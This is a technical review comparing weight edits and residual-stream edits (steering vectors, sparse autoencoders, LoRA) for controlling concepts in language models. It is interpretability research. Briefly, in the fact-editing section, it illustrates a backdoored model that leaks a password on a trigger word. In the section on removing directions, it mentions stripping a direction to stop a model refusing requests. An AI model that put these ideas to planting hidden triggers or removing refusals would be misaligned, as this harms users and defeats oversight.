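# Weight-based and residual-stream methods for editing concepts in language models

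## What is concept editing, and what are its two families?

Concept editing means making a language model express a concept, such as anger, more or less strongly in the text it generates. Some methods do this by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Others leave the weights unchanged and alter the internal state that the model computes while it runs. Researchers have used both kinds of method for similar purposes, such as making a model safer or changing its style. It is harder to determine whether the two kinds also do similar things inside the model.

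Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, give an example with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The prompt was "You discover an old family photo album you've never seen before. You feel". The unedited model continued with excitement and curiosity about the people in the pictures. The researchers then strengthened anger in four ways:

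- With a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the internal state into features, they turned up the feature for anger. The continuation became "angry and frustrated", because the parents had never shared the album.
- With a steering vector, a direction added to the internal state, they got "a strong emotion" and then memories of hostile words and their tone.
- With neuron editing, which rescales a few hundred selected units, the excitement and curiosity stayed and only some later wording changed.
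- With fine-tuning, that is, further training on emotional text, they got a strong connection to the people in the photos, and no anger.

All the methods aim to change the feeling while keeping the situation in the prompt the same. One prompt can illustrate this aim, but it isn't enough to rank the methods.

### Editing a concept and editing a fact

Concept editing is a branch of model editing, which is best known for work that changes facts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates fact editing with a model that reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger word precedes the request. The method ROME first looks for the layer that holds this association, using a technique called activation patching. It runs the model on a version of the prompt with noise added, copies in the activation of one feed-forward layer at a time from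 the clean run, and notes which copy does most to restore the password. ROME then adds a small correction to one weight matrix of that layer so that the model ends its text where the password would have come, ideally without changing anything else about the model.

A fact edit targets one association with one desired answer, but a concept such as anger has no list of right answers. Han and colleagues argue that no set of discrete knowledge units could fully capture a concept, and that the model has already learned most concepts. The task is therefore to find the concept in the model and control how strongly the model expresses it.

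Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, use "concept" in a different sense, to mean the definition that a model gives for a category. They found that existing methods could change such definitions to some extent, but often distorted what the model knew about the category's members. Because this kind of editing changes stored knowledge, it is more like ROME than like making a model angrier.

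### The parts of the model that an edit can touch

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward network, and each of these adds its output to the vector it received. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Writing h_0 for the starting vector, Barez and colleagues give the stream after layer L as

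h_L = h_0 + Σ (attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k), for k = 1 to L.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the total by one more matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each module. For a fixed input, this omission matters little because neighbouring weights can absorb most of the step. But a large edit changes the length of the vector, and therefore the rescaling.

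Suppose an edit adds a vector Δh to the residual stream at layer 20. Because the stream is a sum, Δh is still part of it at the end. Every module after layer 20 also receives a different input, so it may add something different to the stream. The edit can therefore affect the output both directly, through Δh, and indirectly, through the changes in later modules. The indirect effect can be larger.

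Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. Each attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head has two jobs that different weights perform. Its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head looks. They turn the stream at position t into a query and the stream at every position s that it can draw on into a key, and the match between query and key fixes the share A_ts that position t takes from position s. Its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies. The head's addition to the stream at position t is

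Σ A_ts · W_O W_V h_s, summed over the positions s.

Researchers call the first part the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. An edit can affect one without the other. For example, a head may attend to the same words as before but copy something angrier from them, or it may attend to different words.

The feed-forward network treats each position separately. Its first matrix, W_up, and a nonlinear function turn the stream into a long list of activations, usually several times longer than the stream vector itself. Its second matrix, W_down, turns the activations back into an addition to the stream. A neuron is one entry in that list. If neuron j has activation n_j, and w_j is column j of W_down, the network adds

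Σ n_j w_j, summed over all neurons.

So a neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector. For this reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and adjusting model components, defines a neuron as a pair of weight vectors: a "key" that determines what activates it and a "value" that it adds. Llama-3 computes its activations with an extra gating matrix, but the role of W_down is the same.

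Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as anger corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction makes the model's output angrier, and the length of the stream's projection onto it measures how much anger is present. There is no reason to expect the direction to line up with a single neuron. Neurons are special axes within the feed-forward network because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but the residual stream has no such axes. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts.

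Researchers disagree about how far to trust the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all concepts are best described as directions, from a weak one, on which some are. They find good support for the weak version, partly from the success of steering, and cite several counterexamples to the strong one. They also point out that a direction that controls refusal (declining a request) need not be the only way the model represents refusal. The same is presumably true of anger, so two methods could make a model equally angry using different directions, and comparing how angry the outputs are would not reveal the difference.

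### Direct and indirect injection

Han and colleagues observe that all these methods, whatever they alter, change the residual stream by a vector Δh of the same dimension. They call this change the injection of conceptual information, and they sort methods by how the injection happens.

Indirect methods, such as neuron editing and supervised fine-tuning, change the model's parameters, which produces Δh when the altered layer runs. Direct methods, such as steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and probing, write Δh into the residual stream. Probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the model's internal state and can use the classifier's weights as a direction. The experiments cover all of these methods except probing, and for fine-tuning the researchers trained only W_down.

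Neuron editing is classed as a weight-based method, although in the experiments it multiplied activations while the model ran and changed no stored weights. The justification is that multiplying the activation n_j by a factor β has exactly the same effect on the residual stream as multiplying the column w_j by β. The border between the two families therefore depends partly on how one describes an edit.

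Han and colleagues compare the two families using the neuron as a common unit, and they give three reasons for this choice. Interpretability researchers already treat neurons as their fine-grained unit. Neurons are tied to parameters, so operating on a neuron amounts to operating on a weight matrix. Neurons also contribute to the residual stream, so a change in the stream can correspond to a change in neurons.

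The second reason is weaker than the first, because attention heads also contribute to the stream and an injected vector need not come from any component. To assign neurons to a steering vector, the researchers hold the attention output and the earlier stream fixed and calculate which activations would have produced the edited stream. For fine-tuning, they take the columns of W_down that changed most, and for neuron editing, they take the neurons that most raise the probability of the concept word. The paper's overlap figures therefore compare lists based on three different definitions of a method's neurons.

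### Other ways to divide the same methods

Papers commonly divide concept editing methods into two families. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) separates activation editing from parameter editing. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) separates steering with vectors from editing with matrices, but also describes a continuum from temporary prompts, through activation vectors, to fixed weights. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) add prompting as a third kind and divide steering by the source of the vector, which can be a difference between examples, an optimisation, or a learned dictionary such as a sparse autoencoder. Their interest is mainly practical, since steering can be switched off at once but fine-tuning is hard to undo. They also count the 2017 "sentiment neuron" among the ancestors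 of steering. Researchers fixed the activation of this single unit to control the tone of a text, and Han and colleagues would put much the same operation in the opposite family.

Zhang and colleagues classify methods first by the object that a researcher locates (a neuron, a head, a feature, the residual stream) and then by the operation on it, so their categories cut across the two families. Amplitude manipulation scales or replaces an activation, and includes both neuron editing and turning up a feature of a sparse autoencoder. Vector arithmetic includes steering vectors and task vectors (the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original ones). Only the third operation, targeted optimisation, fits within a single family, because it trains a chosen subset of weights.

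Other papers group changes to weights and changes to activations together. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as two ways of controlling a concept that the researcher has already identified. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both as updates to a layer of the form Wh + b. Steering alters only b, while LoRA alters W and is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change to low rank. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares a learned shift in the activations h with a learned shift in W to determine when one can replace the other.

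Some methods belong to both families by design. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues describe, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features of an unwanted concept, then rewrites the columns of W_down that contain them. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering signal into edits of individual heads and neurons. Readers can therefore learn from a method's family where the edit enters the model, but much less about which components matter to its effect.

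### Five meanings of "the same components"

Suppose one researcher fine-tunes a model to be angrier and another steers it to be angrier. The question of whether the two edits use the same components could mean any of the following.

1. The same weights changed: both edits alter the same entries of the same matrices, which is impossible here, because steering alters none.
2. The same neurons inferred: a calculation assigns a list of neurons to each edit, and the two lists largely agree.
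3. The same direction written: at a given layer and token, the two injected changes Δh point the same way, whatever produced them.
4. The same components able to write it: the heads and neurons whose output weights line up with one edit's direction also line up with the other's, whether or not they are active on a given prompt.
5. The same later components carrying it to the output: the heads and feed-forward layers that turn the injected change into different words are the same in both cases.

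We can infer very little about one of these from another, so each usually has to be measured separately. Two edits can rescale the same neurons but push the residual stream in opposite directions, because one scales them up and the other scales them down. A fine-tuned model and a steered model have no changed weights in common, but may still write the same direction to the stream. The exception is when two edits produce an identical Δh at some layer, at every token of the same text, and neither changes a weight after that layer. Everything downstream must then be identical too.

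## How does each method change the model?

To tell whether two edits use the same components, we first need to know how each one produces its injected change, Δh. A toy model makes this easier to follow. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and the second stands for anger. One layer's feed-forward network has three neurons, whose columns of W_down are

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), w_3 = (1, 1).

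On the current token, the activations are 2, 0.1 and 1, so the network adds 2 · (1, 0) + 0.1 · (0, 1) + 1 · (1, 1) = (3, 1.1) to the stream. Assume nothing else has written to the stream, so its value is (3, 1.1). Neuron 2 writes only anger but is barely active. Neuron 3 is active but writes anger mixed with something else. Each edit below is meant to raise the second number.

### Neuron editing

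To find the neurons to rescale for emotions, Han and colleagues use a procedure from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which developed it to find the neurons behind factual statements such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin".

The researcher chooses a word for the concept, such as "anger", and a prompt that the word could complete. The model runs on the prompt, and the researcher records the activation n_j of every neuron. Let P(x) be the probability of the concept word when neuron j has activation x. The attribution score of the neuron is its activation times a gradient, integrated as the activation grows from zero to its actual value:

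score(j) = n_j × ∫ ∂P(α n_j)/∂n_j dα, for α from 0 to 1.

This score equals P(n_j) − P(0), the probability that the concept word would lose if neuron j were set to zero. Han and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points. If each neuron is scaled separately, as the formula specifies, the integral is unnecessary, because one extra run with the neuron set to zero would give the same difference. Gradients save work if all the neurons in a layer are scaled together, because a single backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) then covers every neuron at once. But the score is then only an estimate of what each neuron does alone.

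Han and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 0.1 times the highest score. From these they select the 400 to 500 that recur most often across prompts written in several templates, such as "You feel" and "The emotion in the above scenario is". Dai and colleagues justify this second filter by explaining that some neurons score well on one prompt because of its grammar or wording, and that prompts that differ enough should not share those neurons.

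This method selects about a hundred times as many neurons for an emotion as the earlier work selected for a fact. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000 in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The gap may mean that a model spreads an emotion across more neurons than a fact, but the settings also contribute, because Dai and colleagues used a stricter cut-off, 0.2 of the maximum, and adjusted the second filter until two to five neurons were left.

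The edit itself is a multiplication. Each selected activation n_j becomes βn_j, so

Δh = (β − 1) Σ n_j w_j, summed over the selected neurons.

A β above 1 strengthens the concept and a β below 1 weakens it. In the toy model, tripling neuron 2's activation from 0.1 to 0.3 gives Δh = (0, 0.2). This change is in exactly the right direction, but it is small because the initial activation was small. A neuron with an activation of zero would stay at zero for any β.

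The scoring procedure would select only neuron 3, not neuron 2. Suppose the probability of "anger" rises in proportion to the second number. The three neurons then score 0, 0.1 and 1, and a neuron must score above the cut-off of 0.1 to be selected. Tripling neuron 3 gives Δh = (2, 2), which adds much more anger, along with an equal amount of whatever the first dimension represents.

Even so, choosing neurons by gradient works much better than choosing them by activation alone. When Dai and colleagues silenced the neurons they had found with the gradient, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the activations, it rose by 31%. When they chose neurons only for being highly active, silencing them lowered the probability by just 1.5%, and doubling their activations also lowered it slightly.

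Dai and colleagues also tried a permanent edit. In the columns of W_down for a fact's neurons, they subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. Unlike rescaling, this changes each column's direction. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34% of cases.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

In fine-tuning, the new columns come from training. Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand their data to 1,200 texts for each emotion, then trained W_down in the chosen layer on those texts. This training adjusts the weights to make each next word in the texts more probable.

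If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the layer adds (W_down + ΔW)n to the stream instead of W_down n, where n is the list of activations. The injected change is therefore

Δh = ΔW n.

*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) writes weight edits to feed-forward layers in this form. The formula is simple because no weights before W_down have changed, so the same text still produces the same inputs to W_down. If training had also changed earlier weights, those inputs would differ too, and Δh would combine both effects.

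Suppose training changes column 3 of the toy matrix from (1, 1) to (1, 1.5). Neuron 3 has an activation of 1, so Δh = (0, 0.5). This raises anger without raising the first number, whereas neuron editing would raise both if it increased the activation of this mixed neuron.

A real training step would change other columns as well as column 3. Let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the feed-forward output at one token, and let n_j be the activation of neuron j. Plain gradient descent with step size η changes column j by −η n_j g. On that token, every column moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to its neuron's activation. In the toy model, column 1 would move twice as far as column 3, and column 2 would hardly move. Over many texts, the steps add up to changes in different directions, but a column stays the same if its neuron's activation is zero throughout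 the training texts.

LoRA restricts ΔW to a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + αBA.

If W has d rows and m columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns, where the rank r is small. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which compared several ways of training a model to bring up a concept, used a rank of 4. Training adjusts only B and A and leaves W unchanged. In Llama-3-8B, W_down has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million entries. At rank 4, LoRA trains about 74,000 numbers instead.

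The restriction also confines the injected change, αB(An), to the space spanned by the r columns of B. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so Δh = α(a · n)b, and the activations determine only how much of b the layer adds. With α = 1, b = (0, 0.5) and a = (0, 0, 1), LoRA reproduces the change to column 3 above. With a = (0.5, 0, 1), it also changes column 1 to (1, 0.25), and Δh on this token grows to (0, 1).

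LoRA can be applied to any weight matrix, including those in attention. After training, one can add αBA to W and store the result, so the model runs at its original speed. Wu and colleagues point out that this is impractical when serving many different adapters from one model. Anyone doing so would keep the thin matrices B and A separate, which requires some extra computation.

An older relative of these methods calculates ΔW directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed ROME for facts and treat W_down as a memory in which a pattern of activations, the key u, retrieves a vector, the value z. They obtain u by averaging the activations at the last token of the fact's subject over texts with random openings. To obtain z, they leave the weights alone and search for the output that would make the model give the new answer if the feed-forward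 network produced it at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change the model's general description of the subject. The search for z is itself an edit to the internal state, which the next step makes permanent:

W' = W + (z − Wu)(S⁻¹u)ᵀ / (uᵀS⁻¹u).

Here S records how activations vary together over Wikipedia text. The new matrix returns exactly z for the key u. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that the factor S⁻¹ keeps the change away from directions that many stored keys share. The update has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods have the same objective,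 except that ROME must store the new value exactly, while MEMIT uses a least-squares fit. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 97% of the time with MEMIT and 21% of the time with ROME, which inserted the same facts one by one.

### Steering vectors

With a steering vector, the researcher works out Δh in advance. The usual recipe needs N positive examples, such as angry texts, and N negative ones. The model runs on all of them, and the researcher records the residual stream at one layer and averages the differences:

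v = (1/N) Σ (h_pos − h_neg).

While the model generates text, a few lines of code intercept the stream at that layer and add the vector with a chosen strength k:

h ← h + kv, so Δh = kv.

A negative k weakens the concept. Han and colleagues add the vector at every step of generation. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats the positions for reading and adding the vector as separate choices, but its main tests use the position just before the answer for both.

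Activation Addition, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), gets a vector from one pair of prompts by subtracting the stream for a prompt such as "hate" from the stream for a prompt such as "love". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the differences from many pairs. Suppose an angry text and its calm counterpart differ by (0.3, 1.1) in the toy model, and a second pair differs by (−0.3, 0.9). Each difference contains something besides anger. Their average is (0, 1), and adding it with k = 2 gives Δh = (0, 2).

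Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If every angry text is also louder or ruder than its counterpart, or uses the same few words, those properties remain in the vector. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that this is a serious problem in practice. They find that the averages include unrelated concepts and noise, and that a few tokens dominate them. They therefore weight each example by its relevance to the concept, which they judge from the model's loss instead of the similarity of its activations.

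There are many other ways to compute v, including principal components, clustering and logistic regression (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026, *First-Order Steering*). One can also train the vector, much as one trains weights. Wu and colleagues add a vector w to the stream, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust w to make responses that contain the concept more probable. They used 72 pairs of responses per concept. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept.

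They also proposed a training objective that covers suppression. One half of it adds w and favours the response with the concept. The other half favours the ordinary response after removing from the stream whatever points along w:

h ← h − (max(0, h · w)/‖w‖²) w.

With w = (0, 1), this turns the toy stream from (3, 1.1) into (3, 0), so Δh = (0, −1.1). It would remove less at a token with less anger, and nothing at a token with none. So a method can write directly into the stream and still make a different change at each token.

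LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues also test, has this property when it strengthens a concept. It replaces the stream's coordinates along a few learned directions with values that it calculates from the stream itself. The learned parameters are the same for every input, but the shift they produce is not, so *WAQS* (2026) is only partly right to describe this family as a fixed, input-independent intervention.

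### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns the residual stream h into a long list of feature activations c, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into a stream vector:

c = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
h_rec = W_dec c + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column f_i of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction h_rec is a sum of a few of these directions plus a constant. In the version that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes, training minimises the squared distance between h and h_rec plus a penalty for each active feature.

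Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Knowledge Microscope* that the autoencoder's design resembles a feed-forward network, with features in place of neurons and W_dec in place of W_down. The main differences are that the autoencoder learns to copy its input with as few active units as possible, and that it has many more units. The one Han and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B has 32 features for every dimension of the stream, or about 131,000 at each layer. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the anger feature is number 57,280 in layer 30 and number 97,546 in layer 20.

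To edit a concept, one encodes the stream, sets the concept's feature to a constant C, decodes the list, and replaces h with the result. Suppose the anger feature in the toy model has direction (0, 1) and a current value of 0.5. Setting it to 3 gives Δh = (0, 2.5) if the autoencoder reconstructs the stream perfectly.

It never does. The full injected change is

Δh = (C − c_i) f_i + (h_rec − h),

and the second term is the reconstruction error. If the toy autoencoder reconstructs (3, 1.1) as (2.8, 1.2), then Δh is (−0.2, 2.6). The part (−0.2, 0.1) has nothing to do with anger and would appear even if nobody changed a feature. Han and colleagues leave this term out when they compare the Δh of the different methods, but they include it when they calculate which neurons correspond to an SAE edit. Some of those neurons may therefore reflect flaws of the autoencoder and not the concept.

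This is easy to fix by calculating h − h_rec before the edit and adding it back afterwards, which leaves Δh = (C − c_i) f_i exactly. *Steering LLMs?* does this, and *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, attributes the practice to work at the AI company Anthropic. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) adds a multiple of f_i to the residual stream without any encoding or decoding, so its edit is an ordinary steering vector and the autoencoder is used only to find the direction.

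Adding to a feature pushes every token equally hard, whereas setting it to a constant C brings every token to the same level, so a token where the feature is already strong gets a smaller push. If C is below the current value, the edit weakens the concept, and C = 0 removes the feature. Chen and colleagues set C = 0 to test what a feature contributes to a fact. *AxBench*, which expresses C as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, found that low and high values both brought out more of the concept and made the model worse at following instructions. The paper calls this trend odd, so a higher C may not always bring out more of the concept.

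### Finding the feature for a concept

The features come without labels. The standard way to label one is to collect texts that activate it and have a language model describe what the texts have in common. Doing this for 131,000 features per layer takes a lot of compute. Han and colleagues propose a procedure that starts from the concept and needs less compute.

1. Write a prompt and choose the concept word that should complete it, as in neuron editing.
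2. Run the model and calculate, for each feature, its activation times the gradient of the word's probability: c_i × ∂P/∂c_i.
3. Take the ten features with the highest scores.
4. Force each one in turn to a very high value, such as 100, and let the model generate text.
5. Read which word the model repeats.

With the anger feature set to 100, the model responded to the prompt "You see a beautiful flower, then you feel" by writing "anger" over and over. At that setting, the term C·f_i outweighs everything else in the stream, so the model keeps repeating the word that this direction makes most likely.

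The score in step 2 is nearly the same as the one for neurons. Han and colleagues dropped the 20-point average because it made little difference to the results and took much longer. When the concept takes more than one token, they also use the gradient of the training loss instead of the probability, because the later tokens depend only weakly on the features at the end of the prompt and the gradients of their probabilities are tiny. The loss averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, and they rank features by −c_i × ∂Loss/∂c_i. For a single token, the two scores rank the features in the same order, because taking the logarithm divides every gradient by the same probability. With several tokens, the logarithm gives more weight to improbable ones, whose gradients would otherwise barely affect the score.

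Over 100 sampled sentences, the target feature was among the top ten 79.8% of the time. These misses matter little because it is easy to try a few more sentences. A more serious limit is that some layers may have no such feature. In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, the researchers found only word fragments, symbols and simple words. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature for sadness in layer 15 but none for the other five emotions.

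It is less clear how well the repeated word describes a feature. Han and colleagues also labelled the anger feature of Gemma-2-2B in the standard way, by giving GPT-4 the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most. GPT-4 suggested "Emotional Intensity", which the researchers count as agreement. But that label is broader than "anger", and the sentences included one about killing out of jealousy. The standard label describes what activates a feature, while the repeated word shows how an extreme value of the feature affects the output. The repeated word is probably more useful to someone who wants to turn the feature up, though an ordinary edit increases it much less.

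### What each method needs

The table compares the toy edits and adds a second token, on which the activations are 2, 0.4 and 0.5 and the anger feature is already at 2. The preparation times come from Han and colleagues, who used a single A100 GPU. The LoRA data come from Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Preparation | While the model runs | Δh, first token | Δh, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
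| Neuron editing (β = 3) | 100 prompts; under 30 minutes for Llama-3-8B | Rescale some activations, or store rescaled columns | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.8) |
| Fine-tuning W_down | 1,200 texts per emotion; up to 30 minutes | Nothing extra | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 72 pairs of responses per concept | Nothing extra once merged | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.25) |
| Steering vector (k = 2) | 200 examples; 25 seconds | Add one vector | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
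| SAE (C = 3, perfect reconstruction) | A trained SAE, then a short search | Encode, set one feature, decode | (0, 2.5) | (0, 1) |

The sizes in the last two columns depend on the toy numbers, so they don't show that one method is stronger than another. In the experiments, Han and colleagues chose β, k and C separately on a validation set. For each one, they picked the setting that controlled the emotion best while still passing checks for repeated words and improbable text.

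The SAE row understates the resources the method needs. Han and colleagues leave out the compute for training the autoencoder because they could download one. Anyone working with a model that has no public SAE would have to train one, and the shortage of public SAEs was one reason the study covered only two models. With 131,000 features and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the encoder and decoder for one layer of Llama-3-8B hold about a billion numbers, roughly an eighth as many as the model itself, though Han and colleagues describe the autoencoder as taking up minimal space. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids most of this storage, because setting one feature with the ReLU encoder above then takes only that feature's row of W_enc, its bias and its column of W_dec.

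All the methods require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use any of them. Fine-tuning, LoRA and the search for neurons or features need gradients during preparation, while a mean-difference vector needs only ordinary runs of the model. After preparation, a model with edited weights runs on any standard software, but a steering vector or an SAE needs code that can intercept the residual stream at every token. *WAQS* notes that if the steering direction comes from a nonlinear classifier, one has to recalculate a gradient at each step of generation, which removes much of the reason for using a fixed vector.

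The last two columns show which edits depend on the input. For neuron editing, fine-tuning and LoRA, Δh depends on the activations, so it changes from token to token. An SAE edit changes in size but keeps its direction, apart from the reconstruction error. Only the plain steering vector adds the same vector every time. Kunda and colleagues turn a LoRA's input-dependent shifts into a fixed vector by averaging them over many inputs.

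Han and colleagues describe the methods in almost the opposite way, calling weight-based methods static and residual-stream methods dynamic. They suggest that this difference explains why residual-stream methods controlled emotions better in their tests. Their description differs because they measure the factor by which each neuron's activation would have to change to produce the edit. For neuron editing, that factor is β on every token. A steering vector would always require the same extra activation from each neuron, but that amount is a much larger share of an activation of 0.1 than of 0.4, so the factor varies even though Δh does not. In the residual stream itself, the steering vector is the most rigid of these methods, and it still controlled emotions better than neuron editing or fine-tuning did, so flexibility is unlikely to explain the result.

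## When is a steering vector the same thing as a weight edit?

A steering vector leaves a model's weights unchanged, but a weight edit can often add the same Δh at every token and so produce exactly the same text. For several common edits, a line or two of algebra gives the matching weight change.

### A constant vector is a change of bias

In many models, a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector b, called a bias, to its output. If code adds a steering vector kv at the same point, the network's total contribution to the stream is

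W_down n + b + kv = W_down n + (b + kv).

Storing b + kv in place of b therefore has the same effect as steering. *Why Steering Works* uses this to describe steering as a special case of a parameter update. Llama-3 has no biases in its feed-forward layers, but adding one to a layer of the 8B model takes only 4,096 numbers. In the toy model, a bias of (0, 2) raises anger by 2 on both tokens, as the steering vector does.

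Wu and colleagues compare steering vectors with BitFit, a method that fine-tunes only biases. They conclude that the two would train differently, because a bias usually acts before the layer adds its output to the residual stream and a steering vector acts afterwards. This is true of a bias that still has to pass through a matrix or a nonlinear function. In Llama-3, a bias on W_down would pass through neither, so it would give the same sum and the same gradient as a steering vector added after the layer. But Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, so the effect of the bias would vary from token to token.

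A fixed bias acts on every token, so it cannot reproduce steering that adds the vector only to the tokens the model generates, as some steering code does.

### Removing or amplifying a direction

Steering can also take a direction out of the stream, which researchers have done to stop models from refusing requests. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) sets out the algebra. Let u be a direction of length 1, so that uᵀh measures how much of u the stream contains. The edit subtracts that amount:

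h ← h − u(uᵀh).

Now suppose a layer's output is Wz, where z is the vector that its last matrix receives. Removing u from this output gives

Wz − u(uᵀWz) = (W − uuᵀW)z.

Replacing W by W − uuᵀW therefore removes the u component from the layer's output for every input. In the toy model, with u = (0, 1), the new columns of W_down are (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the output on the first token changes from (3, 1.1) to (3, 0).

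This edit affects only what one layer writes. If earlier layers had written 0.7 of anger to the stream, the weight edit would leave it there, but code that removes u from the stream would remove it. To match that code, one has to edit every matrix that writes to the stream. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, identify these as W_O and W_down. The starting vectors h_0 are also part of the sum, so u has to be removed from them too before the stream is free of it.

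Even then, the match is exact only if the code removes u after every attention module and every feed-forward network. If the code removes u only at the end of each layer, the feed-forward network still receives whatever attention has just added along u.

The same algebra covers amplification. Adding λu(uᵀh) to the stream multiplies its component along u by 1 + λ, and replacing W with W + λuuᵀW does the same to a layer's output. With λ = 1, the anger component of the first toy token doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. Amplification can't introduce an absent concept, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* notes, because multiplying a zero component leaves it at zero. It also makes a negative component more negative, which adding a positive steering vector does not.

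The equivalence does not hold for every steering method. When Wu and colleagues train a vector for suppression, they remove its direction only where the stream's component along it is positive. The amount removed is not a linear function of the stream, so no replacement for W reproduces it.

### Scaling a neuron and adding to a neuron

Neuron editing counts as weight-based because rescaling a neuron is equivalent to rescaling its column of W_down. A small change to the method gives a different result. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) also selects neurons for an emotion, but it adds to their activations instead of multiplying them:

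n_j ← n_j + β n̄_j,

where n̄_j is the neuron's average activation on sentences that express the emotion. The injected change is

Δh = β Σ n̄_j w_j, summed over the selected neurons.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the current token, so this edit is a steering vector built from the columns of the selected neurons. The equivalent weight edit is a bias. If neuron 2 of the toy model averages 0.4 on angry sentences, setting β = 1 adds (0, 0.4) to every token, including tokens on which the neuron is inactive and rescaling would add nothing.

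The sentiment neuron experiments used a third kind of edit, holding the neuron's activation at a fixed value C. Storing that edit in the weights would require adding C·w_j to the bias and setting the neuron's column to zero. The three edits of the same neuron therefore change the column, the bias, and both, respectively. A comparison that lists only the affected neurons would treat them as identical.

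### LoRA as a steering vector of variable strength

A rank-one LoRA on W_down adds Δh = α(a · n)b, so it equals a constant steering vector only if a · n is the same at every token.

This is possible in the toy model because neuron 1 has an activation of 2 on both tokens. With a = (0.5, 0, 0), b = (0, 2) and α = 1, the LoRA adds (0, 2) on each, as the steering vector does. The two match only when neuron 1's activation is 2, and on a token where the neuron is inactive, the LoRA adds nothing.

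A LoRA of higher rank is a sum of such terms, each with its own fixed direction and strength. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, compare this with conditional steering, in which the input determines how strongly to add a vector. They interpret each row of A as measuring a condition and each column of B as a steering vector. The comparison is slightly loose, because the strength in their starting version of conditional steering grows with the square of the measured quantity and so never changes sign, whereas a LoRA pushes the stream backwards along b when a · n is negative.

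They tested this reading on rank-4 LoRAs. One was trained to label each token of a summary as faithful or unfaithful to the source document, and another was trained in the ordinary way to write summaries. In Qwen3-8B, projecting the internal state onto the rows of A separated faithful from unfaithful tokens with a score of 0.75 for the first LoRA and 0.63 for the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then passed the average difference between the two kinds of token through B and added the result to the model's internal state at various strengths. For the first LoRA, factual accuracy rose and then fell as the strength went from negative to positive. It changed much less for the second.

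Any LoRA can be described algebraically as a set of steering vectors, but each vector doesn't necessarily have a clear effect by itself. Two other training methods produced LoRAs whose rows separated the tokens poorly, yet adding vectors through their B matrices could still have a clear effect.

Turning a LoRA into one constant vector discards the variation in its effect between inputs. Kunda and colleagues average the LoRA's first-order effects over a dataset, which gives the constant vector with the smallest mean squared distance from those effects. The toy LoRA that changes column 3 of W_down to (1, 1.5) shifts the two tokens by (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.25). The average, (0, 0.375), differs from each shift by 0.125, which is 25% of the first token's shift and 50% of the second's.

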